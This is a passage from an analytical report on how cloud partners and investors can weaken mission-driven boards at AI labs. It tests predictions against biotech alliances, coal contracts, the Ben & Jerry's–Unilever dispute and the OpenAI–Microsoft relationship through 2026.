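The accounts can be tested against each other. If profit shares cause the pressure, a lab that could replace any supplier within a week would still increasingly favor profit as long as its staff held valuable shares, and adding a second cloud partner would not prevent this. Employees who had sold their shares should press the board less than colleagues who still held theirs. If dependence alone is enough, a supplier with no shares should be able to influence a board on any decision it cares about.

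Part of the chapter's analysis no longer fits Anthropic, because the chapter was about private companies and Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its founders control just over half of the ordinary vote, so a hostile bidder of the kind Hart and Zingales described could not easily take over. But employees who own shares can now see the value of those shares every trading day, including the day the board announces a delay.

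## Testing the predictions on older industries

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, which is too few to test six predictions. If one lab's board gives way to a partner and another's doesn't, the cause could be the contracts, the directors or luck. But over several decades, small companies with new technology have made thousands of deals for money and other help from much larger ones, and researchers have compared hundreds of these deals at a time. Most of the studies record who got which rights and when, but not what a board did afterwards, so they test the reasoning behind the predictions more than the predictions themselves. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the best older case of a board with the legal power to resist its owner.

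### Giving up control when money is short

Like AI labs, small biotechnology companies spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. Many fund it through an alliance with a drug company, which provides money in exchange for rights over the product. The contract can't settle every future decision, so it specifies who will make the important ones: who manages the project, who controls manufacturing, who may sell the product worldwide, and who may keep developing the technology if the alliance ends.

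Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, studied which side gets these rights. According to The Business of Biotechnology's *biotechpharma alliances*, they examined three companies closely and then compared 200 contracts, in which they identified as many as 25 separate control rights. The more money the research company had, the more rights it kept. The evidence was ambiguous on whether it also kept more when its project was further advanced.

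They were testing Aghion and Tirole's 1994 theory that control goes to whoever will make the project most valuable, provided that the research company can afford to pay for control. Suppose a project is worth 100 if the drug company controls it, and the drug company gets 60 of that. If the research company had control, its scientists would work harder and the project would be worth 120, but the drug company would get only 45. A research company with cash could pay the drug company 20 for control, leaving itself with 55 instead of 40 and the drug company with 65 instead of 60. Without cash, it can't make the offer, so the drug company keeps control and the extra 20 is lost.

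This fits prediction 2, that powers fail mainly when a company needs a renewal, new funding or a partner's consent. The loss lasts longer than a board's retreat in a single dispute, because the company signs away the right before any dispute begins. The relevant figure for a lab is therefore its cash when it signed each contract, not its cash now. One weakness of the comparison is that companies with more money may also have had better technology or shrewder managers, and could have got better terms for those reasons.

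A study of good and bad years for raising money partly avoids this problem, because no small company can cause a funding shortage. In *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) found that when stock-market investors supplied less money, small biotechnology companies seemed more likely to pay for research through alliances with large corporations. An earlier version by Lerner and Tsai compared the results of 200 agreements signed between 1980 and 1995. Agreements that were signed in lean periods and gave most of the control to the corporate partner were significantly less successful than other alliances. The two sides were also unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements if the financial markets improved.

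If drug companies had taken control because they would use it best, these alliances should have done at least as well as the others. Their poor results suggest that the research companies gave up control because they had no other way to raise money. The two sides also changed the contracts once money returned, which is hard to explain if the results were poor only because companies with weak projects had to accept such terms. The renegotiations also suggest that some lost powers can be recovered. A lab that gave a partner a veto when money was scarce might negotiate its removal once funding improved, although it could not take back technology that the partner had already learned to use.

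### Taking money from a company that wants the technology

A start-up can often avoid a powerful partner by raising money from venture capitalists, who mainly want a financial return. Established corporations usually want access to the start-up's technology as well. In *Swimming with sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008) studied when start-ups take corporate money anyway. They followed 701 American technology ventures in five industries through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. The sample included about 11% of the technology ventures funded in those years. Corporations invested in about one round in five, and 55% of the ventures took corporate money at least once.

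In interviews, investors and founders described what the ventures had to fear. One corporate investor said that its stakes gave it leverage in contract negotiations with start-ups and a say in their product development. A venture capitalist warned that a company that takes such money before it is strong enough "becomes a development arm for the corporation". Many corporate investors preferred not to sit on a start-up's board, because a director's duties to the start-up could conflict with the corporation's own plans. Anthropic's partners hold mostly non-voting shares, but that alone doesn't make them passive investors either.

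Katila and colleagues estimated how several factors changed the probability that a corporation would invest in a given round.

| Factor | Effect of a one-standard-deviation increase |
|---|---|
| Amount of money raised in the round | 10% higher |
| Need for manufacturing in the venture's industry | 4% higher |
| Later funding round | 4% higher |
| Effectiveness of secrecy in protecting inventions | 2% higher |
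| Effectiveness of patents in protecting inventions | No significant effect |
| Need for marketing in the venture's industry | No significant effect |

Prediction 3 holds that a company's powers fail fastest where its partner can absorb its staff, technology and customers. The ventures' behavior fits this prediction. They took corporate money more readily when their technology was harder to absorb, either because they could keep it secret or because it was already built into a product. Patents probably helped less because filing one reveals information to competitors.

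The support is indirect, however. Corporations may prefer later rounds simply because they can see by then which ventures are good. The figures for secrecy come from a 1994 survey of research managers in each industry, so they don't show that any particular venture relied on it. The study also doesn't follow ventures after the investment, so it shows what founders guarded against but not how often corporations took their technology.

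Start-ups took corporate money more often when venture capital was plentiful, whereas biotechnology companies turned to corporations when other money was scarce. The two results are consistent if a company's alternatives determine the terms it gets. When venture capital is plentiful, a start-up can add a corporation to a group of other investors, and 84% of the rounds with a corporation also had a venture capitalist. When money is scarce, it may have to accept the corporation alone and give it control. Katila and colleagues suggest that the most desirable start-ups had more power than the corporations that invested in them. This gives some support to prediction 1, that a partner is more dangerous when it is hard to replace, but neither study measured how a board's decisions changed as one partner's share grew.

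### Coal contracts and the timing of disputes

A coal mine and a power station can become dependent on each other, much as a lab and its cloud partner can. A power station built next to a mine would pay heavily to bring coal from elsewhere, and the mine might have no other customer nearby. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) compared 277 coal contracts and found that the two sides signed longer contracts where investments specific to their relationship mattered more. Hold-up theory predicts this, because each renewal gives one side a chance to exploit the other, and longer contracts mean fewer renewals.

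The same company often chooses both where to build and what contract to sign, which makes it hard to tell whether the investment caused the long contract. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, separated the two using the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which made some power stations less dependent on particular coal. Kacker compared changes in contracts for the utilities the law affected with changes for other utilities over the same period. The companies moved to shorter, fixed-price contracts where the investments became less specific.

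Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) studied contracts for coal from the Powder River Basin, a large mining region in Wyoming and Montana. Most of their results supported the theory, but mines that had set aside more capacity for a customer had shorter contracts, where the theory predicted longer ones. Contracts were also shorter between companies that had traded before, probably because they trusted each other more or knew better what to expect. The finding about capacity matters for labs because a data center built for one of them is also dedicated capacity. SpaceXAI built up a great deal of capacity for Anthropic under contracts that either side will soon be able to end with 90 days' notice.

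Prediction 2 also implies that disputes should be rare in the middle of a detailed contract, which can be tested on coal contracts too. When coal prices fell in the mid-1980s, power stations could have saved money by escaping contracts they had signed at higher prices. Joskow concluded in *The Performance of Long Term Contracts* (1989) that the two sides preferred keeping to their contracts over renegotiating, breaking them or going to court. The two sides were less rigid after the 1990 pollution law, since *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* disputes the claim that long contracts stopped the industry from adjusting to it. This may be because a fall in price lets one side gain only at the other's expense, whereas a new pollution rule can give both a reason to change the contract.

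Long contracts are only one response to dependence. In *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, Drees and Heugens (2013) statistically combined 157 tests of the theory. They found that companies also respond by forming alliances and joint ventures, merging, and sharing directors, and that these arrangements tend to make them more autonomous. This is the broadest support for prediction 6, that labs will respond to dependence by diversifying or integrating. But the average can hide large differences between companies. Many of the biotechnology companies that responded to dependence by forming alliances in lean years gave up control in the process. Casciaro and Piskorski also found that a company is less likely to merge with a partner that hardly needs it, so a lab in that position will probably have to look for other suppliers.

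### How Unilever got round the board of Ben & Jerry's

The consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to an independent board. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe what followed in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, drawing mostly on court filings and news reports. They are highly critical of the directors, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

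The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the other nine directors chose their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of the nine. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive, ran the finances and operations, and kept every power the agreement did not give to the board. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the directors had specific rights and Unilever had the residual ones.

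For twenty years the two sides settled their conflicts in private, though the directors sometimes thought about suing. The company launched flavors in support of progressive causes and posted political messages, which cost Unilever little. That fits prediction 5, that a board keeps its powers over matters its partner doesn't much care about. A possible exception came in 2008, when Unilever's chief executive for the brand proposed closing a factory in Vermont. The board says Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected. The account comes from the board's own lawsuit, and Fried and Reiter don't say how much closing the factory would have saved.

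The open conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. The Ben & Jerry's board made this decision over Unilever's objections. Unilever's chief executive for the brand added a promise to stay in Israel through "a different arrangement", and the board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales in some places while selling in others, which made a partial withdrawal difficult. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares.

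In June 2022, before the license ran out, Unilever settled a lawsuit with the licensee by transferring the Israeli business to him, which let him keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely under Hebrew and Arabic names. The board's refusal to renew the license still stood, but he no longer needed the license. This is the failure in which a decision formally stands but assets move out of the board's reach. It also supports prediction 3, since Unilever could transfer the business without the board's help.

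The directors' legal powers still gave them some leverage. They sued, and in the settlement Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. It later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise help the farmers who grew them. Fried and Reiter describe this as the directors using their own hold-up power. But Unilever then rejected the groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, and in June 2025 Unilever cut off funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been getting about $5 million a year.

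Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in late 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required the remaining directors to sign its code of conduct. Those directors resigned instead, leaving only the owner's two appointees. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. If the changes stand, the board will have lost its powers during a corporate restructuring, as prediction 2 suggests. The board also gained those powers during a restructuring, when Unilever still needed to close its purchase of the company.

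The dispute gives weaker support to prediction 4, that a partner holds back when it depends on the other side. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, so Unilever had little reason to protect the relationship once the trouble Ben & Jerry's caused threatened the whole group. But Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's rather than supplying it. Anthropic's cloud partners cannot rewrite its bylaws or give away its business, so they would have to put pressure on its board in other ways. A partner with a broad license to a lab's models would be closer to Unilever's position.

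### Whether a mission board can do too much

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts, as other critics do, that mission boards will do too little because investors, founders and staff with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that such boards can also do too much. Investors cannot remove the directors, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards directors for benefiting society, so little restrains a board that misjudges its mission. Fried and Reiter call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which the directors harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. Their examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's board in 2023.

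They see Anthropic as safer for investors because a large enough majority of its stockholders can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it appointed. They call this a "kill switch" and expect other companies with mission boards to copy it, but they concede that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They also doubt that one or two careful companies can do society much good, since less careful competitors will take any profitable work the careful ones refuse.

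Two companies are weak evidence for a general risk, and there are few other cases. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors but are controlled by bodies whose aims largely match those investors' interests, while Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors. The harm to Unilever is also hard to isolate. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in value in July 2021, but it published disappointing results at about the same time, and *Business Insider* linked the fall to rising commodity prices. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after both the boycott and a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK.

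Ben & Jerry's could also support those who expect mission boards to do too little. The board avoided a public fight for two decades, and when it had one, the owner won. On this reading, the directors overestimated their real authority in 2021. Such a mistake could lead directors to act when the condition for acting, (1 − r)B > pL, is not met. In the earlier example, a decision worth 30 had a 20% chance of reversal, so its expected value of 24 exceeded the expected loss of 20. If the true chance of reversal or evasion is 90%, the expected value is only 3.

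Fried and Reiter also mention the possibility that taking a stand mattered more to the directors than succeeding. The condition leaves this out because it counts a benefit only if the decision survives. If the directors in the example also valued the stand itself at 18, they would act even with a 90% chance of failure, since 3 + 18 is more than 20. A partner that assumed they cared only about results would underestimate how willing they were to act.

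### What does not carry over to AI labs

A drug company that copies a patented molecule can face a lawsuit, but much of what a lab knows about training models is protected only by secrecy. Katila and colleagues found that secrecy mattered and patents did not, so this difference may be smaller than it seems. But a start-up can keep its secrets in its own building, while a lab runs its models on its partners' machines. The lab can encrypt its files and restrict access, but it also has to trust the partner's security. Prediction 3 may therefore be more important for labs than it was for the start-ups in that study.

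New drugs also go through a standard series of trials, so an alliance contract can release money or transfer rights when a trial succeeds. AI models have no such series that every company and regulator accepts. Google's and Amazon's funding for Anthropic depends on revenue, computing capacity and other contracts, none of which measures whether a model is safe. The Internet of the late 1990s may be a closer comparison. In *Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999*, Elfenbein and Lerner studied more than 100 alliances between web portals and other companies. They treated the alliances as incomplete contracts, because unforeseen events were common in the business and deals were costly to write and enforce.

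Labs also have fewer possible partners. A biotechnology company could approach many drug companies, and a start-up that disliked one corporate investor could try another or go to a venture capitalist, but only a few companies can supply compute on the scale a leading lab needs. Money alone would not solve that problem, so the biotechnology results probably understate how much control a well-funded lab could lose. Labs also outgrow their contracts much faster than power stations do. A power station burns a fairly predictable amount of coal, and a ten-year contract can cover most of it. A lab with a ten-year contract may need more chips within a year, which gives its partner the kind of chance to demand better terms that coal companies signed long contracts to avoid.

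The biggest difference is in the sums involved. The average funding round in Katila and colleagues' sample was about $4 million, and Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is about 30,000 times that. Losing its whole stake in one of those start-ups would have done a large corporation little harm, but Amazon's stake in Anthropic is large enough that losing it would matter. The older studies are therefore a weak test of prediction 4, because few of the large partners in them had much to lose.

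## Testing the predictions on OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has come closer than any other leading lab to getting everything from one partner. By 2023 Microsoft was its only large cloud supplier, its biggest investor and one of its main routes to business customers. Outsiders know more about this relationship than about any other because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued both companies for betraying the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and brought out years of emails, text messages and testimony. Both sides slanted this evidence. Musk's lawyers picked documents that made Microsoft look powerful, and Microsoft's executives had good reason to play down the company's influence when they testified.

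### How OpenAI came to have one supplier

OpenAI used to change suppliers easily. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, found that in 2016 OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million. When talks about renewing that deal went badly, Sam Altman arranged $50 million of computing from Microsoft instead. A year later Microsoft refused to provide 10,000 servers for a project on the video game Dota 2, so OpenAI took the project to Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips.

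In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing and a commercial license to its technology. Microsoft got no seat on the board, but the agreement required investors to approve mergers, changes of structure and other "Major Decisions", with votes in proportion to the money each had put in. Microsoft had put in 85%, so it could block any of them. It invested $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

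Microsoft also became dependent on OpenAI. GeekWire reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". According to Fortune (2025), the contract also barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, and limited the size of the models it could train. Each company would therefore have struggled to replace the other.

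Microsoft's money influenced OpenAI's priorities well before any open conflict. In 2022 Altman told employees that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, possibly as much as $10 billion. Mira Murati, then a vice president, wrote in her notes that this was the goal people in the company cited most. OpenAI enlarged its sales team in response, which didn't require outvoting any director.

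The board was also poorly informed about products. Two directors learned from Twitter in November 2022 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella whether he had "any preference" about when OpenAI should start charging for it, and Nadella replied that sooner was better. Altman's request is evidence that Microsoft had some real authority over the timing, but it is only one exchange, and Altman already wanted to move quickly because OpenAI was short of computing capacity.

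### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman without asking anyone, including Microsoft (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Fried and Reiter give the sequence of events, as does GeekWire.

| Date | Board | Microsoft | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Tells Murati, now chief technology officer, about the coming dismissal | Knows nothing | Know nothing |
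| Friday 17 November | Dismisses Altman at noon and makes Murati interim chief executive | Hears 10 to 15 minutes before Altman does; says publicly that it remains committed to OpenAI | The company's president, Greg Brockman, and several researchers resign; many others say they will |
| Saturday 18 November | Talks to Altman | Prepares a new subsidiary that could employ Altman's team | |
| Sunday 19 November | Replaces Murati with Emmett Shear and stands by the dismissal | Announces that Altman, Brockman and colleagues will join Microsoft | |
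| Monday 20 November | | | About 700 of 770 sign a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft |
| Tuesday 21 November | Agrees to reinstate Altman and replace most of its members | Comments on possible new directors | |

Employees were threatening to quit before Microsoft offered anyone a job. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Nadella testified that he made the offer because staff were planning to quit en masse, according to California Insider. But 700 employees sent their letter after the offer, and in it they named Microsoft as the place they would go.

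Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's whole team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and the OpenAI shares they had not yet earned. That is nearly twice the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI, and about $32 million per employee. Nadella said hiring them was not his preferred outcome, but it would have been worse if they had gone to competitors. GeekWire's account does not suggest that Microsoft threatened to withhold computing power.

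### Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors

On 21 November, while Altman was negotiating his return, he asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. The court released the names at the 2026 trial. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board later.

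Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers was too unpredictable and called the choice too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers anyway, and Summers joined the new three-person board with Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with" the proposed board, which suggests that Microsoft's opinion mattered to him.

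When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. A partner can therefore weaken a board's oversight of safety without opposing safety, by preferring directors who will keep the business stable.

The choices made that night have had a lasting effect, because the nonprofit's directors elect their own successors. By 2026 Taylor chaired a board of eight that still included D'Angelo and now included Desmond-Hellmann and Altman. This resembles Pfeffer and Salancik's prediction that outside control works through the choice of leaders. But Altman, who wanted his job back, had at least as much influence on the choice of directors as Microsoft did.

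Microsoft also pressed for and got a board observer seat at OpenAI, which let it attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in OpenAI's direction, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Competition regulators were examining such partnerships more closely by then, according to ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat*. Their scrutiny may have ended an arrangement that OpenAI's board could not refuse.

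### The staff without Microsoft, and Microsoft without the staff

If Microsoft had offered the staff nothing, many would probably still have threatened to leave, since resignations had begun on the first evening and other AI companies wanted to hire them. But each employee would have had to find a job and give up unvested shares without knowing how many colleagues would follow. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Without it, the revolt would probably have been slower and smaller, and the board would have had time to explain itself and win some people back.

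If Microsoft had made the offer and only Altman, Brockman and a few researchers had accepted, OpenAI would have kept nearly all its staff, its models and its new chief executive. Microsoft could have slowed the supply of chips, but it sold products built on OpenAI's models and had little to replace them with. The board would probably have survived that week, though it might have suffered for its decision when OpenAI next needed money. The staff's threat therefore mattered more than Microsoft's offer, but the two together put much more pressure on the board than either would have alone.

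Microsoft's offer strengthened the employees' position partly because of what the directors valued. When an executive accused the directors of letting the company die, one answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Directors who believe this can withstand a threat to ruin the lab. If 700 people had scattered among dozens of employers, the work that worried the directors would have slowed down. Under Microsoft's offer, the same people would have continued that work under Altman, at a company that already had a license to OpenAI's technology and had no board bound to a mission like OpenAI's.

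The offer raised r, the chance that the decision would achieve nothing, in the condition for acting, (1 − r)B > pL. Suppose Altman's removal was worth 30 to the directors (B) and they put the expected loss from a ruined company at 5 (pL). They would hold firm as long as r was below about 83%. If the offer raised r to 90%, the expected value of the removal would fall to 3, and they would give in.

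The directors may have had grounds to sue. If the ban on Microsoft's AGI research already applied in November 2023, a new laboratory led by Altman could have broken it. But the staff could have left within days, and a lawsuit would have taken months.

There are three possible explanations besides Microsoft's power. One is that the board was badly prepared. It had some case against Altman, since the director Ilya Sutskever had prepared a report, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). But it gave Murati less than a day's notice, told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Murati and Sutskever then signed the staff's letter. Nadella called the board's handling "amateur city" and said nobody ever gave him a more specific reason for firing Altman. A board with a willing successor and a convincing explanation might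 have kept enough staff to make Microsoft's offer harmless.

Altman's standing with employees may matter even more. They were following him, and Microsoft's offer was attractive largely because he would lead the new team. If the board had dismissed an unpopular chief executive, the same offer might have drawn a few dozen people. The third explanation is employee equity, which gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back. Microsoft evidently thought their shares mattered to them, because it planned to replace what they would lose. We can't tell these explanations apart from the outcome alone.

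### What Microsoft's consent was worth in 2025

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is a clearer test of a partner's power, because the staff were not in revolt and Microsoft had a specific right it could use. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights from 2019 covered this change.

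OpenAI had to complete the conversion by the end of 2025 to receive new money from a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Microsoft could have blocked that money by refusing to sign. But Microsoft also wanted things from OpenAI, including a longer license and the freedom to build its own advanced models.

OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree how many shares Microsoft would get in exchange for its capped claim on OpenAI's profits. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation would have helped Microsoft if its claim was worth a roughly fixed sum. For example, a claim worth $50 billion would be 28% of a company worth $177 billion, but only 14% of one worth $353 billion. They settled on 32.5%, which SoftBank's investment diluted to about 27%. At OpenAI's new valuation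 of $500 billion, that stake was worth about $135 billion.

The table lists the main terms before this agreement, after it closed on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and after the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced the following April.

| Subject | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supply | Microsoft alone at first, later a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal; OpenAI promises to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the "primary" cloud |
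| Sales through other clouds | Restricted | Allowed for some products, but not for direct access to models by software developers | Allowed for all products, which normally appear on Azure first |
| License to models and products | Exclusive, with no right to future models once OpenAI's board declares AGI | Exclusive until AGI; lasts through 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, but an independent panel must verify it | No longer affects OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments |
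| Microsoft's own AGI research | Barred | Allowed, with size limits on models that use OpenAI's technology | |
| Revenue sharing | Payments in both directions | OpenAI pays until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft stops paying |

The nonprofit board's greatest loss was the power to declare AGI on its own. Under the old contract, that declaration could have cut Microsoft off from future models. After October 2025, the board needed a panel to agree, and Microsoft would keep its license through 2032 even if the panel did. The board lost one of its few powers over Microsoft when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent.

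Microsoft's veto explains only part of the bargain. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and already owned 49% of the capped-profit company, so it would have received a large stake in any fair conversion. It also gave up its right of first refusal, which was valuable to a cloud company. Outsiders can tell that Microsoft used its veto to negotiate, but not how much of its 27% stake it would have received without the veto.

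Besides Microsoft's approval, OpenAI needed the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, for any plan in which the nonprofit would give up control. In May 2025, after talks with the two offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI abandoned its original plan, which would have left the nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. In the final version, the nonprofit kept control of the company's board. The attorneys general also obtained the mission-only clause on safety, and the company's charter protects directors from liability for following that clause.

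Microsoft and the attorneys general had similar vetoes, but Microsoft used its veto to get shares, sales and technology, while the attorneys general used theirs to keep the nonprofit in charge. Under hold-up theory, a partner should bargain mainly for money, and most of what Microsoft got fits that prediction. The new AGI terms also protected Microsoft's commercial interests, but they did it by weakening OpenAI's board.

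### How OpenAI won more freedom in 2026

Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. A deal that large must have taken more than six days to negotiate, so OpenAI had probably been waiting for Microsoft's right of first refusal to end. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI added $100 billion to the cloud contract over eight years, according to Index.vn. In an April memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses.

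The April amendment removed that limit. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI could by then already buy computing elsewhere and had deals with Amazon and Google. The amendment allowed it to sell all its products through them. In return, Microsoft no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI could no longer end its own payments early by reaching AGI. GeekWire, citing a report by *The Information*, puts the cap on those payments at $38 billion.

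OpenAI had once needed Microsoft for nearly everything, but it was now negotiating almost as an equal, mainly because it had grown. Its revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, which made it a customer that every large cloud company wanted and gave new investors a reason to put in money. It also needed far more chips than one supplier was likely to provide, so it signed a huge contract with Oracle. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in early 2026 that having several suppliers gave it "resilience and, critically, compute certainty".

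Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI made it easier for Microsoft to give up its exclusive rights. If sales through Amazon added $10 billion to OpenAI's value, the stake would gain about $2.7 billion. A partner that only sold computing to OpenAI would have had no such gain to offset the loss of exclusivity.

Microsoft was also reducing its need for OpenAI. It formed a "superintelligence" team in November 2025, days after the new contract let it pursue AGI alone, and presented its own frontier models in June 2026 (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). By July it was using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). Microsoft AI reports in *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) that its Excel model performs about as well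 as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, at a lower cost.

In October Microsoft announced a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, whose main training had taken 38 days in August and September on about 16,000 chips. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI unit, told staff that it outperformed the model underlying GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the computing power. GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, but Microsoft did not need to match the best one to replace OpenAI in spreadsheet software. In *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, Ehsan (2026) argues that MAI-Base-2 limits OpenAI's bargaining power. Microsoft AI published *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) in November.

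OpenAI therefore lost some leverage over Microsoft when it gained its new freedom. In 2023 Microsoft had few other sources of advanced models, but now it can make its own. Microsoft still earns a great deal from OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, so a break would hurt, but it would damage Microsoft's products less each year.

### Whether the nonprofit gained too

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, came out of the restructuring with 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. That stake was worth about $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. The foundation also kept control of the company's board and gained the safety clause. It did substantially better than it would have under OpenAI's original plan, but it kept control because of the attorneys general rather than OpenAI's stronger bargaining position.

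Besides the AGI declaration, the nonprofit lost its right under the old structure to all profits above the investors' caps. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, thought in 2019 that the cap was too high to be "terribly constraining". By January 2023 Smith was projecting a return of $92 billion on Microsoft's $13 billion, and less than three years later Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion. If the projection was close to the cap, OpenAI removed the cap just as profits were about to start going to the nonprofit.

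Having several cloud suppliers should help the foundation's directors, because Microsoft can no longer threaten OpenAI's entire supply. But OpenAI obtained these suppliers by promising to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Unless it can cancel or postpone much of that spending, the directors face less pressure from any single partner and more from the need to keep revenue growing. The foundation may also lack the means to judge independently. Nadella testified that he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. There may have been some he did not know about, but directors without their own staff would have to rely on the company's executives to tell them whether a model was safe.

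### Scoring the six predictions

| Prediction | Score | Main evidence | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share and replacement time | Undecided | The board acted boldly with one cloud supplier, but lost within days | The board was badly prepared |
| 2. Renewals, funding and consents | Supported in 2025, contradicted in 2023 | The board lost its AGI power when OpenAI needed consent, but lost the fight over Altman ten months after a funding round | An employee share sale was pending in 2023 |
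| 3. Staff, technology and customers | Supported | The board gave in two days after Microsoft offered to hire the staff | Altman's standing and employee equity |
| 4. The partner's own dependence | Supported | Microsoft publicly stood by the partnership during the crisis | Microsoft could get its way by hiring people |
| 5. Matters cheap to the partner | Undecided | Few small disputes are public | Lawsuits mostly bring out large disputes |
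| 6. Diversifying or integrating | Supported | OpenAI signed contracts with Oracle, Amazon and Google | One company could not supply enough chips |

The evidence supports Prediction 1 more strongly for the lab than for its board. OpenAI got better terms from Microsoft as it found other suppliers and investors. But the test set in advance was whether the board would refuse more often, and the board made the boldest decision in OpenAI's history when Microsoft was the company's only large cloud supplier. Almost all the directors have changed since then, so even a long period without conflict would not show whether extra suppliers had made the board more or less free.

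Prediction 2 failed in 2023 because it assumes that a partner has to wait for a contract to expire or for a lab to ask for something. Microsoft didn't have to wait, because its contract with OpenAI did not require OpenAI's employees to stay. An assessor who had read only the cloud and investment agreements would have thought the board was fairly safe that November.

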